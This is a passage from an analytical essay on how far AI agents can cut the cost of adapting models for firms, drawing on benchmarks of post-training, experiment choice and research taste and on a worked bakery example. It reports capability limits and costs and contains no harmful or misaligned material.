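Practice more than doubled the first model's score and brought it level with GPT-5.5. Developers pay for this training once, and it could make every later adaptation cheaper, so it belongs in *F*. But all the tests are public and scored automatically. Gao and colleagues also downloaded useful datasets in advance, including some that other agents had used in published runs, so their agents had less searching to do than someone starting on a new problem.

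The new scores aren't directly comparable with those from March. GPT-5.4 scored 20.2% in the March paper and 26.21% here, so changes to the benchmark or the setup may account for about six points. If the makers' tuned models still score around 51%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is about 15 points behind them. On the shorter version of the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash closed 63% of the gap on average. That version covers mathematics, coding and function calling, but leaves out creative writing and health advice, where another model judges the answers.

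Agents' results vary just as much when they use reinforcement learning. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six tasks, some of which required them to collect a model's attempts in a simulated environment and train the model on the outcomes. On ALFWorld, the simulated household in the shopping and box-pushing experiments, one agent raised a model's score from 5.97 to 93.28 by first having it imitate examples and then using reinforcement learning. On DeepSearchQA, which tests answering questions by searching, the gain was only 2.75 points, small enough to be chance. Replacing the model that drove the agent could change the gain on an interactive task from almost nothing to 78 points.

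Imitation gave the best final result on every task except ALFWorld. The agents in PostTrainBench also relied on it, and only the Claude models ever added reinforcement learning. Relying on imitation may weaken the adapted model's other skills, because in the study by Huan and colleagues, it damaged those skills much more than reinforcement learning did. That would matter to a developer who wants to keep adding skills to one model, though it might not matter to a firm that wants a single-purpose service.

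### Choosing experiments

An engineer adapting a model also has to decide what to try next, since each training run takes time and money. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from programming. One model, the Researcher, proposes an experiment in words. Another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then interprets the result and proposes another experiment. This cycle repeats until the Researcher has used 40 hours on an H100 or 120 hours have passed.

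Their eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models and predicting people's preferences. They recruited 24 experts, who worked through the same programming model, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. The main measure is

*compute multiplier = computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed*

when both reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, which corresponds to matching in about 17 hours a result that took the expert all 40. With only eight tasks, the uncertainty is large, and the plausible range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The trend is clearer. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

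An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. A firm could therefore run the model on a problem 30 times for the price of one attempt by an expert. This is strong evidence that agents can reduce the engineering part of *c*, if the firm can reliably score the attempts.

Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring rule and the validation data from four tasks, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. No expert attempted the harder version, so experts' performance might have fallen just as much.

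The two models usually responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess at the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a held-out part of its training data, and those scores often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 was better at guessing what counted as success, but these were standard research problems with plenty of similar public data, whereas a model could not look up how one particular laboratory distinguishes a macrophage from something that resembles one.

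Models were also worse than experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same training, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A firm relying on it might replace a working system with one that scored higher only by chance.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. Inventing methods may be important if automated researchers are to solve continual learning, but most adaptation doesn't require it, because fitting a model to a factory or a law firm usually means combining existing methods.

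### Choosing the problem

In TasteVal, people chose the problems. Other tests suggest that models are worse at choosing problems, although these tests measure rather different things. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, from August 2026, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with experts' judgements of which is better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

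*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar result in political science. It compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives partly contrary evidence. Given the research literature up to 2025, AI agents were about as good as researchers at choosing broad directions, but much worse at choosing concrete approaches. But the benchmark scores proposals by how closely they match what researchers published in 2026, so it would count a good idea that nobody else had as a failure. The only finding common to all three results is that models that run experiments well can still be weak at deciding which experiments are worth running. At a bakery, the equivalent decision is whether to spend money on detecting spoiled flour or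 on something else.

### What agents leave for people to do

AI agents reduce the engineering cost of adaptation more than any other part. They can write training code, choose experiments and find public data, often for tens or hundreds of dollars. They can also build environments when the material is already public. But Svanberg and colleagues estimated that if only engineering became much cheaper, most visual work would still not be worth automating, because each firm would still have to pay all the other costs.

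Private data still has to come from the organization that owns it. An agent with internet access can find thousands of coding exercises, but a hospital has to give it referral letters, after either removing patients' names or getting permission to use them. The agent may then label most of the letters itself. A doctor would still have to settle cases where two departments disagree about what counts as urgent, because the agent couldn't find the answer by searching.

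PostTrainBench and TasteVal also end once the agent has a final score, so they don't include upkeep. An agent could probably retrain a model cheaply once someone noticed that conditions had changed and supplied new examples. XCON's maintainers had to keep up with new computers every year, and an agent in their place would still have needed DEC's engineers to tell it which parts fitted together.

Real-world trials may be the hardest part to speed up. Suppose an agent builds the bakery's flour checker for $300 and retrains it every year for the same price. Over five years, that would cost less than $2,000, while the checker would save about $65,000. Engineering cost $2.87 million in the original estimate. The bakery could now afford a camera and some of the bakers' time for taking photographs.

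The bakery would still need to know how often the checker misses spoiled flour. As with the robots, showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row, so the checker would have to catch 300 bad batches without a miss. If two bad batches arrive each week, that takes almost three years. Sharing results with other bakeries or spoiling some flour on purpose would shorten the wait, but people would have to prepare the flour and confirm that it was bad.
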